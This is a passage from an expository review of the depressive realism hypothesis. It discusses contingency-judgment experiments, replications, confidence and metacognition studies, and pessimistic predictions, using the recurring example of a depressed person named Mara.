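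*Accounting for individual differences* concludes that the nondepressed participants were correct under these conditions. That is too generous, because a person can't learn what pressing would have done from a pause in which pressing is impossible. Still, if the pauses explain the difference, the groups drew on different information, and the dysphoric group's answer was right because the group ignored some of what happened. A further series of experiments, *Accounting for depressive realism in contingency judgments*, also suggests that the treatment of inaction matters, since depressive realism appeared only when students had to choose between "pressing" and "not pressing" options.

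Msetfi and her coworkers suggested that dysphoric people ignore the pauses because they spend that time ruminating, or dwelling on their low mood and its causes. Other researchers later tested this idea on patients.

#### How often people press

A simpler explanation concerns what participants do during the task. Someone who wants the light on may press almost every time. Suppose she presses in 36 of the 40 trials and the light again comes on 75% of the time:

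| | Light on | Light off | Chance of a light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed (36 trials) | 27 | 9 | 75% |
| Did not press (4 trials) | 3 | 1 | 75% |

ΔP is still zero, but she has only four trials in which to see what happens when she does not press. If the light had come on in two of those trials instead of three, the chance of a light without a press would have looked like 50% and ΔP like 0.25. With 20 such trials, one light more or less changes ΔP by only 0.05. Even if the true chance of a light is 75% whether or not she presses, she will see exactly three lights in four trials without a press only 42% of the time. She has also seen the light follow her press 27 times, against 15 times for the person who pressed in half the trials.

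In *Dysphoric Mood States are Related to Sensitivity to Temporal Changes in Contingency*, Msetfi, Murphy and Kornbrot (2012) distinguish the contingency that an experimenter programs from the one that a participant experiences. If nondepressed people press the button more often, the two groups have in effect taken different tests, and a difference in their ratings does not show that either group reasons better.

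Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012) tested this explanation in two studies in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*. In the first, 49 psychology students tried to make a flash reappear on a screen by pressing the space bar. The flash came back after either one second (a success) or five seconds (a failure). The students had no control over this, because a preset schedule made 38 of the 50 trials successes whatever they did. The median student pressed in 88% of trials, close to the 36 out of 40 in the table. On average, the students rated their control at 37 out of 100.

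Students with more depressive symptoms pressed less, and this link was fairly strong (a standardized coefficient of −0.52, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). They also rated their control lower, but that link was weaker (−0.27) and just short of statistical significance. When Blanco and colleagues accounted for pressing, the link between symptoms and ratings shrank to −0.06, while pressing still predicted the ratings. The lower ratings could therefore result from passivity.

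A correlation of this kind cannot rule out that low mood affects pressing and ratings separately. In the second study, Blanco and colleagues told one group of their 198 online volunteers to press often and the other to press half the time to find out whether pressing worked. Symptoms no longer predicted how much people pressed. They did not predict ratings of control either (0.01), although the amount of pressing still did (0.33).

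This is good evidence that the effect depends on what people do, but the second study has two weaknesses. It had no group that could press as it liked, so we cannot be sure that the effect would have appeared in this sample without the instructions. The instructions also barely changed the ratings. Volunteers told to press often did so in 65% of trials and rated their control at 31, while the others pressed in 48% and rated it at 26, a difference in ratings that could easily be due to chance. Most of the study's evidence that pressing raises ratings therefore comes from differences among people who received the same instructions, and those who pressed more may have done so because they already believed it worked.

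Blanco and colleagues accept that several mechanisms may contribute. They add that therapists often encourage depressed patients to be more active, and that if activity produces illusions of control, patients who recover this way may come to overrate their control a little. Mara would then judge some things less accurately when well than she does now, simply because she would be trying more things.

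#### Results in favor of depressive realism

Msetfi and colleagues tried to avoid all these problems by measuring behavior instead of ratings. They gave 48 students, 24 of them dysphoric, two buttons and asked them to produce as many flashes as possible in 50 seconds. One button produced a flash on 85% of presses and the other on 15%, and halfway through they swapped. A flash never came without a press, so the result of not pressing was clear. The dysphoric students pressed about as often as the others. Over the whole session, they made 50.1% of their presses on the button that was better in the second half, close to the even split that the programmed probabilities implied. The other students made 47.6% of their presses on that button. Msetfi and colleagues took this as unexpected support for depressive realism.

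The goal, however, was to produce flashes, and the best way to do that was to press only the better button. Averaged over the session, the nondepressed students pressed the better button about 84% of the time and the dysphoric students about 83%. Neither group switched reliably faster when the buttons swapped. So the dysphoric students' presses matched the probabilities a little more closely, but this did not help them produce flashes.

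A more conventional result in favor of the effect comes from *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, a 2018 study in which the correct rating was again zero. People with few depressive symptoms rated their control at 14.9 on average, and people with more symptoms at 1.2. The difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and both averages had wide margins of error. It is in the direction Alloy and Abramson would predict, but one such result is weak evidence when other studies find no effect.

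### Clinically depressed patients

All the studies so far relied on questionnaires, and most of their participants were students or online volunteers. Researchers have tested people with a diagnosis much less often.

In 1995 Dobson and Pusch tested 45 women in three groups of 15 and described their results as "limited support" for depressive realism. A study with groups that small has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, so the result is only weak evidence for or against depressive realism.

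*Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) is more informative, because it compared psychiatric patients who had major depression with nondepressed people both when the button worked and when it did not. When the button worked, the patients underestimated their control. When it did nothing, they were less likely than the others to overestimate their control, but largely because they thought the light had come on less often than it had. They were no more likely than the others to use the right method, comparing the two probabilities, and both groups relied on cruder rules of thumb.

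Two errors can cancel out in this way. A patient might wrongly judge her control by how often she got a light, and also remember too few lights. Her bad memory then lowers her rating, which brings it closer to the correct answer of zero when the button is useless but further from the truth when the button works. The patients gave more negative answers throughout, and nothing here suggests that they were more sensitive in the signal detection sense.

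These patients underestimated their control when the button worked, whereas the dysphoric students in the 1979 study did not. The difference fits Beck's suggestion that only mild low moods leave judgment accurate. But the studies were three decades apart and used different samples and procedures, so severity is only one possible reason. A direct test would give nondepressed, dysphoric and clinically depressed people the same task, with and without real control.

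Venkatesh, Moulds and Mitchell, in *Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample* (2018), tried to make the effect as large as possible by using a button that did nothing, a light that came on in 30 of 40 trials, and pauses of 15 seconds. They compared 28 people in a depressive episode, identified by clinical interview, with 39 who had no current episode and few symptoms. Before the task, half of the participants ruminated for about nine minutes on the causes and meaning of their feelings, while the rest pictured neutral things such as the layout of a classroom. If rumination protects people from the illusion of control, the depressed people who ruminated should have rated their control most accurately.

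Participants who were induced to ruminate gave, if anything, higher ratings of their control, though this could have been chance. Venkatesh and colleagues note that they induced rumination before the task and cannot say what people were thinking during the pauses. Depressed participants gave somewhat lower ratings than the others overall, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people in every condition rated their control well above zero.

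Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that they did not find depressive realism, but their figures are less decisive. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.19 standard deviations in favor of the nondepressed group and 0.80 in favor of the depressed group, and 0.80 would be a large effect. Their Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 1.29, slightly favoring a difference between the groups. The study shows that the depressed patients had an illusion of control, but it was too small to settle whether their illusion was weaker than that of the nondepressed group.

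One further analysis counts against the effect. Venkatesh and colleagues had told everyone to press in about half of the trials, and they repeated their comparison without the 19 people whose number of presses was furthest from the average. Among the remaining 48, both groups rated their control at about 35 out of 100. The margin of error was again wide because there were so few people, but one would expect this result if differences in pressing had produced the original gap.

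### The 2022 replication

The best-known recent test is *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, by Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022). They preregistered the study, recording their plans beforehand so that they could not choose a favorable analysis after seeing the data. They recruited 246 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 134 undergraduates. They measured depressive symptoms with questionnaires, so the study concerns dysphoria, not diagnosed depression.

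Each person did 40 rounds of the task in one of three conditions. In two of them, pressing the button had no effect on the light, which came on in a quarter of the rounds in one condition and three-quarters in the other. The Medical Republic's *Sorry, depression doesn't mean you're more realistic* describes the third condition, in which the light came on after 75% of presses and never without a press. ΔP in that condition was 0.75, so a person who denied having any control would have been badly wrong.

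Dev and colleagues added three kinds of measurement to the classic task:

- They asked about control throughout the 40 rounds as well as at the end, so they could see whether an illusion arose during the task or only when people looked back on it.
- They measured anxiety and other aspects of mental health as well as depression.
- They had participants take an intelligence test and estimate their own scores, as a separate check for overconfidence.

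Neither sample's results supported depressive realism. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, online workers with more symptoms overestimated their control, the reverse of the 1979 finding. Dev and colleagues think anxiety may have caused this. Among the undergraduates, symptoms made little difference to perceived control. Symptoms were unrelated to overconfidence on the intelligence test.

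The reversed result in the online sample calls for the same caution as the original effect, because it appeared in only one of the two samples and nobody has yet separated out the effect of anxiety. The main finding, that more depressive symptoms did not go with better judgment, has stronger support because the study was larger than the 1979 one and tested both useless and working buttons.

### Alloy's reply

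Alloy denied that the new study seriously challenged her work. In an interview for a New York Times article that Jordan News republished as *Sadder but wiser?*, she said that Dev and colleagues had not directly replicated the original experiment, and she listed several differences.

Her best point is that their nondepressed participants showed no illusion of control. According to depressive realism, depressed people lack an error that others make, so a task on which the others make no error cannot reveal the difference. But this point cannot explain why the online workers with more symptoms overestimated their control. It also raises a problem for the original claim, because if nondepressed people judge their control correctly in a task so close to the original, their supposed optimism must be fragile too.

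Alloy also objected that the new team had repeatedly asked participants how likely the light was to come on if they pressed. The original students had been asked only at the end. The repeated questions may well have mattered, because they prompt people to keep track of the probabilities they need to answer correctly. If so, a few questions can make a nondepressed person as accurate as depression supposedly does.

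Alloy's complaint about timing is weaker. She pointed out that Dev and colleagues screened people for symptoms in advance, so participants' moods might have changed by the day of the task. Such changes could hide a modest effect by blurring the difference between people with many and few symptoms, but they would not normally reverse it.

Finally, Alloy said that the team had recreated only the second of her four experiments, which had the least robust findings. That is fair for the two conditions with a useless button. But later researchers usually took those conditions as the basic demonstration of depressive realism, and Dev and colleagues also added a condition with a working button. Their results don't support conclusions about the third and fourth experiments, in which students won or lost money.

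So she was right that it was not a direct replication. Brian Nosek, a psychologist who coordinated a large project to repeat published experiments, called it "a solid piece of work" in the same article but added that no replication is definitive. The 1979 results could be correct for those students under those conditions.

In the same interview, Alloy said that depressive realism appears only under particular conditions, and that the general claim that depressed people see the world more accurately "simply isn't true." This matters more for Mara than the dispute over procedure, because someone who wanted to trust Mara's view of her own life on the grounds that depressed people are realists could not cite even the hypothesis's coauthor in support. The conditions also make the hypothesis harder to test. The more of them it needs (no observer, long pauses, a frequent light, a free choice of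 when to press), the easier it is to blame a failed replication on a missing one. Researchers could avoid this by agreeing on the conditions before running the test. The pooled effect across studies so far is small.

### Control over a light and opinions of oneself

Beck's model predicts distortion mainly in matters people care about, and few people care whether they can control a light bulb. An earlier review quoted in the LessWrong post found some evidence for depressive realism, but weaker evidence in studies that were more like ordinary life.

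Judging one's control is also different from judging one's worth. If Mara correctly concludes that the button does nothing, she has no reason to think less of herself, because it would do nothing for anyone else either. If she wrongly concludes that it works, she does not necessarily overrate herself as a colleague or a friend. Her belief that she is bad at her job depends on the quality of her work and the standard she holds it to, and the task measures neither.

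Venkatesh and colleagues suggest a version with more at stake, in which the participant would decide on each trial whether to compliment a stranger, and then judge how much control she had over whether the stranger smiled. By the same arithmetic, if the stranger smiled after 15 of 20 compliments and after 5 of 20 silences, ΔP would be 0.50. A depressed person might underrate her control here even if she judged the light correctly, because a missing smile is easier to take personally than a light that stays off. She could also judge her control correctly and still believe that the stranger smiled out of pity, which a researcher could check only by asking the stranger.

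## Self-ratings, confidence and predictions checked against outcomes

A researcher needs some record of Mara's work or of later events to check what she thinks of herself and her future. Psychologists have checked such beliefs against other people's opinions, scores on simple tasks, lists of everyday events and public statistics. The choice of standard can determine whether the same gloomy person looks insightful or deluded.

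### Social skill as others see it

In 1980 the psychologist Peter Lewinsohn and his colleagues had depressed people and two comparison groups hold small-group discussions. Observers rated each person's social skills, and the participants rated their own. The depressed people gave themselves low ratings, and the observers largely agreed with them. The other participants rated themselves higher than the observers did. Supporters of depressive realism have cited this result ever since.

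Self-ratings that match observers' ratings are realistic only if the observers are right. Whitton, Larson and Hauser (2008), in *Depressive Symptoms and Bias in Perceived Social Competence Among Young Adults*, point out that observers who don't know a person tend to judge her social skills too harshly. If two people each deserve 6 out of 10 and strangers give them both a 5, the one who rates herself 5 will seem realistic, and the one who correctly rates himself 6 will seem to overrate himself. Teachers may be no more accurate than strangers. In one study, adolescents rated their own social competence higher than their teachers did, which could mean that the adolescents were too optimistic or that the teachers were too pessimistic.

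Whitton and colleagues compared self-ratings of social competence with friends' ratings instead. Their 133 participants were in their twenties, and nearly half had been patients in a psychiatric hospital as adolescents. Each named two people, mostly friends or partners, who had known them for about eight years on average. These two sorted 100 statements from least to most characteristic of the participant, and nine of the statements concerned social competence. The more depressive symptoms participants had, the lower they rated themselves relative to their friends' ratings. Those with few symptoms rated themselves higher than their friends did, and those with many rated themselves lower.

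The participants chose their own judges, who were probably kinder than strangers would have been, but kindness that was the same for everyone could not explain why the gap changed with symptoms. The way the gap was calculated is a bigger problem. Because participants and friends had used different scales, Whitton and colleagues converted each rating into a distance from the sample's average and subtracted one from the other. This makes the average gap zero whatever people think of themselves, so if all 133 had overrated themselves by the same amount, the calculation would not have revealed it. The study is therefore good evidence that people's self-ratings fall relative to their friends' ratings as symptoms increase, but it can't show at what level of symptoms people see themselves correctly.

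If a depressed patient says she is hopeless with people and her therapist believes her, he may spend months teaching her social skills she already has.

### Confidence when everyone performs equally well

Tasks with right and wrong answers don't need judges, but depression can impair concentration, so a depressed person may do worse than others and have good reason to feel less sure of herself. Researchers therefore adjust the difficulty for each participant with a staircase procedure. In a common version, two right answers in a row make the next question harder and one wrong answer makes it easier. The difficulty settles where a step up is as likely as a step down. Someone who is right with probability *p* gets two in a row right with probability *p*², which equals one half when *p* is about 0.71. So everyone ends up getting about 71% of the answers right, and those who are still less confident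 than others can't justify it by a lower score.

Seow, Fleming and Hauser (2025), in *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory*, gave 327 online participants two tasks. In one, they saw two boxes of dots for a third of a second and chose the box with more dots. In the other, they had to remember which animals they had just seen. After each answer, they rated how likely they were to be right, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident in both the visual task and the memory task. Seow and colleagues also measured participants' broader opinions of themselves, among which low self-esteem was most strongly linked to anxiety and depression.

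Such underconfidence is puzzling because people who keep performing well should eventually notice. Katyal, Huys and colleagues (2025) investigated why it lasts in *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, using a computer game played by 230 people and then by another 278. Players judged whether a bush held more raspberries or blackberries, or which of two fruits they had just seen. They rated their confidence after each answer (local confidence) and estimated how well they had done overall after each block of answers (global confidence). In some blocks, an "auditor" occasionally told them, always truthfully, whether an answer was right. This feedback came mostly after right answers in some of these blocks and mostly after wrong answers in others.

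This selective feedback had a very large effect on players' overall estimates (1.77 standard deviations in both experiments), even though their performance stayed the same. Players with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident in individual answers and in their overall performance, but they responded to the auditor about as strongly as the others. However, feeling unusually sure of an answer raised their overall estimates less than it raised other players'.

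If this also happens at work, Mara could finish a report, know that it is good, and still not count it toward her opinion of herself as an employee. Her manager's praise would then raise that opinion more than her own satisfaction would. This fits poorly with cognitive immunization, the discounting of good news, though it is easier to accept praise for counting berries correctly than for being good at a job. Katyal and colleagues also had the second group choose words that described themselves, both before and after the auditor's feedback. After mostly negative feedback, players accepted more negative words relative to positive ones, but mostly positive feedback brought no matching improvement.

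A study published in 2026 followed 162 users of a smartphone app for eight weeks. They rated their symptoms twice a day and played a dot-counting game every second day, again with a staircase. Those with more symptoms on average were less confident in single answers (a correlation of −0.24) and in their overall performance (−0.26). When a person's symptoms were worse than usual, her confidence in her overall performance was slightly lower that day (−0.08), but her confidence in single answers was not reliably lower. Mood did not predict confidence two days later, and confidence did not predict mood, so the study does not support the idea that losing confidence brings on low mood, or the reverse.

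The app study's results partly agree with those of Katyal and colleagues. In people with more symptoms, confidence in single answers on one day had less influence on overall confidence at the next session. But this was generally as true when confidence was unusually low as when it was unusually high, so it looked more like changes in either direction didn't last than like people were discounting success in particular. On days when people felt more worthless or guilty than usual, their confidence in single answers and their overall confidence were, if anything, more closely linked, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

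In most of these studies, "underconfidence" means being less confident than other people who perform equally well, not necessarily less confident than one's score warrants. If everyone gets 71% right, and healthy people think they got 80% right while dysphoric people think they got 72%, the dysphoric people are underconfident by this definition but almost perfectly accurate. A similar pattern appeared in a study in which 60 people estimated how many trials of a memory task they had got right. On average they overestimated, but those who had lost more of their capacity for pleasure overestimated less. Dev and colleagues, by contrast, found no connection between symptoms and overconfidence on an intelligence test. The staircase studies are therefore strong evidence that depressive symptoms go with lower confidence, but much weaker evidence that this confidence is too low.

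### Knowing which answers are right

Studies of depression have found conflicting results on metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Sensitivity is hard to compare between people because someone who finds a task easy also has clearer grounds for her confidence. Researchers correct for this with the M-ratio. They work out how well a person would have to perform to produce her pattern of confidence if she used all the information behind her answers, then divide that by how well she actually performs. A ratio of 1 means that her confidence reflects all of that information, while a ratio of 0.8 means that some of it is lost.

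Hong, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive deficits in major depressive disorder*, compared 66 patients, diagnosed by senior psychiatrists, with 99 healthy people. The participants solved 72 puzzles, deciding in each whether two shapes made of blocks were the same shape seen from different angles. The patients did worse, felt less confident and had lower metacognitive sensitivity. Their M-ratio was also lower, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.039).

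This study is valuable because few studies of confidence use diagnosed patients, but it has two weaknesses. It didn't use a staircase to adjust the task's difficulty to each person, so the M-ratio was the only correction for the patients' worse performance. Hong and colleagues also describe calculating the performance score from how often people were confident when right and when wrong, which is already a measure of confidence. If they did this, confidence affects both halves of the ratio, and a lower ratio is hard to interpret.

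Results from other studies are mixed. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment in which sad memories, pictures and videos made healthy people less confident without changing their M-ratio. Reliable estimates of sensitivity need hundreds of answers from each person, which few studies have. The app study had them and found practically no relation between symptoms and a closely related ratio (a standardized coefficient of −0.04). People with more symptoms seemed to need more evidence before they would call themselves confident. Earlier studies had found better sensitivity, worse sensitivity or no difference.

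Studies find fairly consistently that depressive symptoms lower confidence, but they haven't settled whether the symptoms change sensitivity. If Mara ranks her own reports from worst to best, the ranking is probably more reliable than her opinion that they are all bad.

### Predictions of everyday events

Mara's "Nothing will improve" is a prediction, and researchers can check predictions against what later happens. Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis (2006) did this in *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events*. They recruited 153 people online whose symptoms ranged widely in severity. Participants estimated how likely each of 40 events was to happen to them in the next 30 days, and later reported which had happened. People with severe symptoms were too pessimistic. Those with few symptoms leaned toward optimism, but not by a statistically significant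 amount. People with more symptoms also made less precise predictions about undesirable events. According to Whitton and colleagues, the link between symptoms and pessimism in this study held for women but not for men.

People with mild symptoms showed no systematic bias in either direction. This is consistent with Beck's suggestion that a mild low mood leaves judgment accurate, but it could also happen without any special insight. If bias changes gradually from optimism to pessimism as symptoms get worse, it has to pass through zero somewhere. An average bias of zero can also result from large errors in opposite directions that cancel out.

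*Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study of this kind by Joseph Maffly-Kipp, Daniel Strunk, Robert Zhou and Jay Fournier, who recruited 372 adults with either very high or very low symptom scores. Three times, a month apart, participants estimated the chance that each of 40 events would happen to them in the coming month. They also reported which of the same events had happened in the past month. Half of the events were positive, such as receiving a gift, and half were negative, such as getting a headache.

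The high-symptom group predicted fewer positive events than they experienced, and the low-symptom group predicted more. The high-symptom group also experienced fewer positive events than the low-symptom group, so their lower predictions were partly justified. In an invented example, people with few symptoms expect 48% of the positive events and experience 40%, while people with many symptoms expect 24% and experience 30%. The two groups' predictions differ by 24 points, of which 10 reflect a real difference in their lives, 8 come from the first group's optimism and 6 from the second group's pessimism. A researcher who compared only the predictions would attribute all 24 points to depression.

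For negative events, people with more symptoms made larger errors but were not consistently too pessimistic, which matches the imprecision in the 2006 study. In a separate study of 65 undergraduates, symptoms of both anxiety and depression were associated with expecting bad events, but only symptoms of depression were associated with expecting good ones not to happen.

Maffly-Kipp and his colleagues also found that after a positive event, the high-symptom group raised their estimate for the next month more readily than the other group did, but had often lowered it again by the third survey. When they changed their estimate for a negative event, they tended to keep the new one. Maffly-Kipp told Dolan that unstable beliefs about positive events "could contribute to cycles of hope and disappointment in depression". A study of exam grades suggests one reason good surprises may have little lasting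 effect. PsyPost's *Depressed individuals take less joy in surprising good outcomes* reports that students with depression felt less pleased than others when a midterm grade beat their expectations, but felt as bad as the others when it fell short.

We learn much less from pessimism on a questionnaire when nobody records what happens next. In *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure*, Booth, Aydın and colleagues (2026) had 228 Turkish students rate how likely various events were, using phrases like "would probably happen to me". The gap between their ratings of negative and positive events correlated at 0.66 with depressive symptoms, a very strong association for this field. The correlation is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the measure's 24 events partly for their correlation with symptoms. They call the gap "probability bias", but it shows only that some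 students are more pessimistic than others, not that any of them are wrong.

Most depressed people do not expect that nothing will ever improve. *Depressed People Believe that Life Gets Better*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research in which depressed adults rated their past and present satisfaction with life about the same but expected the future to be better. Michael Busseri, one of the researchers, cautions that this may be wishful thinking rather than something they believe they will achieve. If Mara literally means that nothing will improve, she is more pessimistic than the typical depressed person in that study.

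### Forecasting the World Cup

In a 2013 paper, Kriti Jain, Neil Bearden and Allan Filipowicz examined people's forecasts of the chances of different results in matches at the 2010 World Cup. People with more depressive symptoms made less accurate forecasts. The forecasters couldn't influence the results, which were public, whereas people have some influence over whether they take a trip or quarrel with a partner and are often the only witnesses to such events.

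This is a clean test of one version of depressive realism, because anyone can look up the scores and no forecaster could change them by giving up. If low mood made people better at weighing evidence in general, it should have helped them here. The review *Costs and benefits of realism and optimism* (2015) likewise concludes that depressive realism does not seem to extend to random future events or to judgments about other people, though it finds some support for the effect in judgments of time and of one's own circumstances. The soccer study gives little evidence about Mara's view of herself, because healthy people have no obvious motive to hold a flattering illusion about a match between two foreign teams, and so depression has none to remove.

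### Changing one's mind after good and bad news

A pessimist may start from a gloomy belief, learn too little from good news, or both. The belief-updating task tries to separate these. A participant goes through the following steps:

1. She reads the name of an event, such as a burglary at home, and imagines it happening to her.
2. She estimates the chance that it will happen to her in her lifetime.
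3. She sees the average chance for people in similar surroundings, which the researchers have taken from official statistics and similar sources.
4. After going through all the events, she estimates her chance of each one again.

Suppose she puts her risk of a burglary at 40% and learns that the average is 30%. This counts as good news, and if she lowers her estimate to 33%, she has moved 7 points toward the average. If she had started at 20%, the same average would have been bad news, and raising her estimate to 23% would have moved it 3 points. Psychologists call it optimistic updating when people consistently change their estimates more after good news than after bad news. Healthy people usually do this in the standard version of the task.

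In 2014 Christoph Korn and colleagues reported that people with major depression changed their estimates by about the same amount after good and bad news. The experiment had only 37 participants. In *Losing the rose tinted glasses* (2014), Neil Garrett and others in the same research group then found a similar pattern in participants who were in a brain scanner. They used 80 negative events, and most of their depressed participants had mild or moderate depression. Two regions on the right side of the brain responded more strongly to bad news in the depressed participants than in the healthy ones.

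Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022), in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, carried out the first independent replication. They compared 54 people who scored at least 15 on the PHQ-9 with 56 who scored 4 or less, and added 40 positive events to the usual negative ones. The table shows how many percentage points people moved their estimates toward the average and what fraction of their original error they corrected. For a positive event, good news means the event is more likely than the person thought.

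| Events | Group | Moved after good news | Moved after bad news | Error corrected after good news | Error corrected after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Few symptoms | 12.5 | 8.0 | 52% | 36% |
| Negative | Many symptoms | 10.5 | 11.3 | 38% | 54% |
| Positive | Few symptoms | 7.8 | 7.8 | 58% | 30% |
| Positive | Many symptoms | 8.8 | 10.3 | 60% | 38% |

For negative events, the first two columns of figures replicate the earlier result. People with many symptoms appear to respond about equally to good and bad news. But their initial errors were larger on the pessimistic side, so good news gave them more to correct, and they corrected a smaller fraction of it. Measured by the fraction corrected, their bias toward bad news was as large as the healthy group's bias toward good news. For positive events, both groups corrected more of their error after good news. The resistance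 to good news among people with many symptoms therefore appeared only for negative events, although Hobbs and colleagues had too few participants to be sure of that difference.

The averages they report also allow a rough check of people's first estimates against official figures. For negative events, the group with few symptoms started about 4 percentage points too high and the group with many symptoms about 14 points too high. For positive events, the groups started about 16 and 9 points too high, respectively. Because both groups tended to overestimate, the group with many symptoms happened to be closer to the official figures on positive events by expecting fewer of them. This comparison applies only to the averages, since a person without a job or a partner can reasonably think that her own chances differ from other people's, and the dysphoric participants were more often unemployed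 and single.

In both groups, about 58% of participants disagreed that the statistics were accurate. When Hobbs and colleagues excluded these participants, the difference between the groups grew.

### The statistical objection to the updating task

Punit Shah, Adam Harris and other critics have argued that the task can make rational people look optimistic. (Shah later helped carry out the replication.) The standard version compares the average risk with a person's estimate of her own risk. But whether the average is good or bad news depends on what she had thought it was, and researchers using the standard version don't ask her.

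Suppose a woman believes that 40% of people like her will suffer a burglary. She has a large dog, which she thinks halves her odds. Odds of 40 to 60 become 20 to 60, so she estimates her own risk at 25%. Then she learns that the average is only 30%. With the dog, odds of 30 to 70 become 15 to 70, so she should lower her estimate to about 18%. But the task counts the 30% figure as bad news because it is higher than her original 25%. It therefore scores her 7-point drop as a move in the wrong direction, and she appears to be rejecting bad news.

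The reverse can happen to someone who thinks he is at greater risk than average, so the two mistakes might cancel out. But if more people consider themselves safer than average, the bad-news trials will contain more of these misclassified answers, and people will seem to ignore bad news. For many misfortunes, most people really are safer than average, because a few people at very high risk pull the average up.

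If depressed people are less inclined to think themselves safer than average, the task will misclassify their answers differently, and the groups could look different even if they learn in the same way. Correcting for the size of people's errors, as Hobbs and colleagues did, does not solve this, because the errors are measured from the same starting point.

Researchers can test the critics' argument with positive events. If people tend to think they are less likely than average to experience a rare positive event, the same mistake should make them look pessimistic. It did in one experiment with healthy people. Defenders of the task replied that this experiment had used invented probabilities and very common events, such as going to one's favorite restaurant. When they used the events' real probabilities, people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news, for both positive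 and negative events. A third study found optimistic updating only for negative events, and so did Hobbs and colleagues when they measured updating in percentage points.

A better reply is to ask people what they think the average is. When an experiment did this for 80 negative events, people still changed their estimates less after bad news than after good news, and less than a rational calculation from their own answers would require. So the scoring may exaggerate optimistic updating in healthy people, but it doesn't seem to fully explain it. The evidence on depression is weaker, because Hobbs and colleagues did not ask for the average. *Evaluation of Early Ketamine Effects on Belief-Updating Biases in Patients With Treatment-Resistant Depression* did, and more studies of depressed people could easily do the same.

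Experiments with other tasks suggest that starting beliefs may matter more than learning. In *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating* (2022), students estimated how popular they would be as partners in an imaginary internship, first without any information and then as they learned whom others had chosen. Students with more symptoms specific to depression tended to give lower initial estimates, while those with more symptoms specific to anxiety tended to respond more strongly to bad feedback. *Belief updating in depression is not related to increased sensitivity to unexpectedly negative information* (Kube, Kirchner and colleagues, 2019) compared 76 people who had depressive symptoms with 81 healthy people and found no sign that those with symptoms overreacted to disappointing news. Someone who wants to correct Mara's expectations may therefore have to ask where they came from,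 since she may handle new evidence no worse than others do.

### Self-reported outcomes and online volunteers

In both studies that tracked everyday events, participants reported for themselves what had happened. Depressed people may forget good events or decide that they don't count, but this would make the studies understate their pessimism about such events. If Mara expects 24% of good events to happen, reports that 30% did, and actually experienced 36%, her forecast is 12 points too low, not 6. Careless use of the percentage scale is also unlikely to explain the pessimism. Careless answers drift toward the middle of the scale, so a group that experiences fewer good events should overestimate them more, but the high-symptom group underestimated them.

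Reports of negative events are less trustworthy. Two people may each have a similarly tense dinner with a partner, and only the depressed one may call it a conflict. If she had predicted a conflict, her own report will make the prediction look correct. Memory can cause a similar problem when researchers ask about past expectations. In the experiments in *Hindsight Bias in Depression*, people with more symptoms misremembered their expectations as worse than they had been when an imagined event turned out badly. They also thought the bad outcome had been more inevitable. The prediction studies avoid this memory error because people wrote down their estimates in advance.

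Asking for percentages may understate people's pessimism. Booth and colleagues cite evidence that people are less pessimistic when they have to give a number than when they choose a phrase such as "quite likely", perhaps because they calculate when giving a number. A person who tells a friend "Nothing will improve" might put the chance of improvement at 30% on a form.

Most of these studies recruited volunteers online and measured symptoms with questionnaires, but the participants in some of them were quite ill. Hobbs and colleagues estimated from earlier research that about 93% of their high-scoring group would meet the criteria for a depressive episode, though they did not interview anyone. A larger problem is that the most severely depressed people may never take part or may soon drop out. The app study kept only 162 of its original 976 participants, mainly because most of the others had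 missed too many sessions, so its results exclude anyone too depressed to open an app every second day.

### Predictions that help to come true

The high-symptom group in the study by Maffly-Kipp and his colleagues expected fewer positive events and also experienced fewer. Their low expectations may have helped to cause the lack of positive events. For example, someone who expects to have a bad time at a party might stay at home and meet nobody. Low expectations may also affect mood directly. Zetsche (2019) suggests that a bad mood is harder to bear for someone who expects it to last. Booth and colleagues cite research in which pessimistic expectations predicted later depressive symptoms and self-harm.

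A prediction can come before an outcome without causing it. A person who is poor or alone may expect few trips or gifts because she knows her circumstances make them less likely. Fatigue could keep her home from a party even if she expected to enjoy it. One way to test whether low expectations contribute to bad outcomes would be to compare events that people can bring about, like trips, with events that depend on others, like gifts. If low expectations cause bad outcomes mainly by discouraging effort, they should come true more often for trips than for gifts.

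Experiments that change people's expectations provide better evidence. Katyal and colleagues greatly raised and lowered the overall confidence of people playing a game, and neither the players' accuracy nor the difficulty they could handle changed noticeably. Low confidence therefore does not seem to do much harm on a short task that everybody has to finish. In ordinary life, people who lack confidence can avoid trying at all, which the players could not do.

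Simply imagining a better future is not a reliable remedy. Oettingen, Mayer and Portnow (2016) distinguish positive fantasies from positive expectations based on past performance. Fantasies may go with fewer depressive symptoms at the time, but they have predicted little effort and success, which could make people more depressed later.

A self-fulfilling prediction can also hide a false belief. Suppose each of Mara's job applications would have a 30% chance of leading to an interview, but she thinks the chance is 5%. She sends none and predicts, correctly, that she will have no interviews this month. A researcher who only compared her prediction with the outcome would call her realistic. Yet if she had sent ten applications with independent outcomes, her chance of at least one interview would have been about 97%. To find her mistake, the researcher would have to ask what she thinks would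 happen if she applied, and then persuade her to apply.

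## What the meta-analyses find

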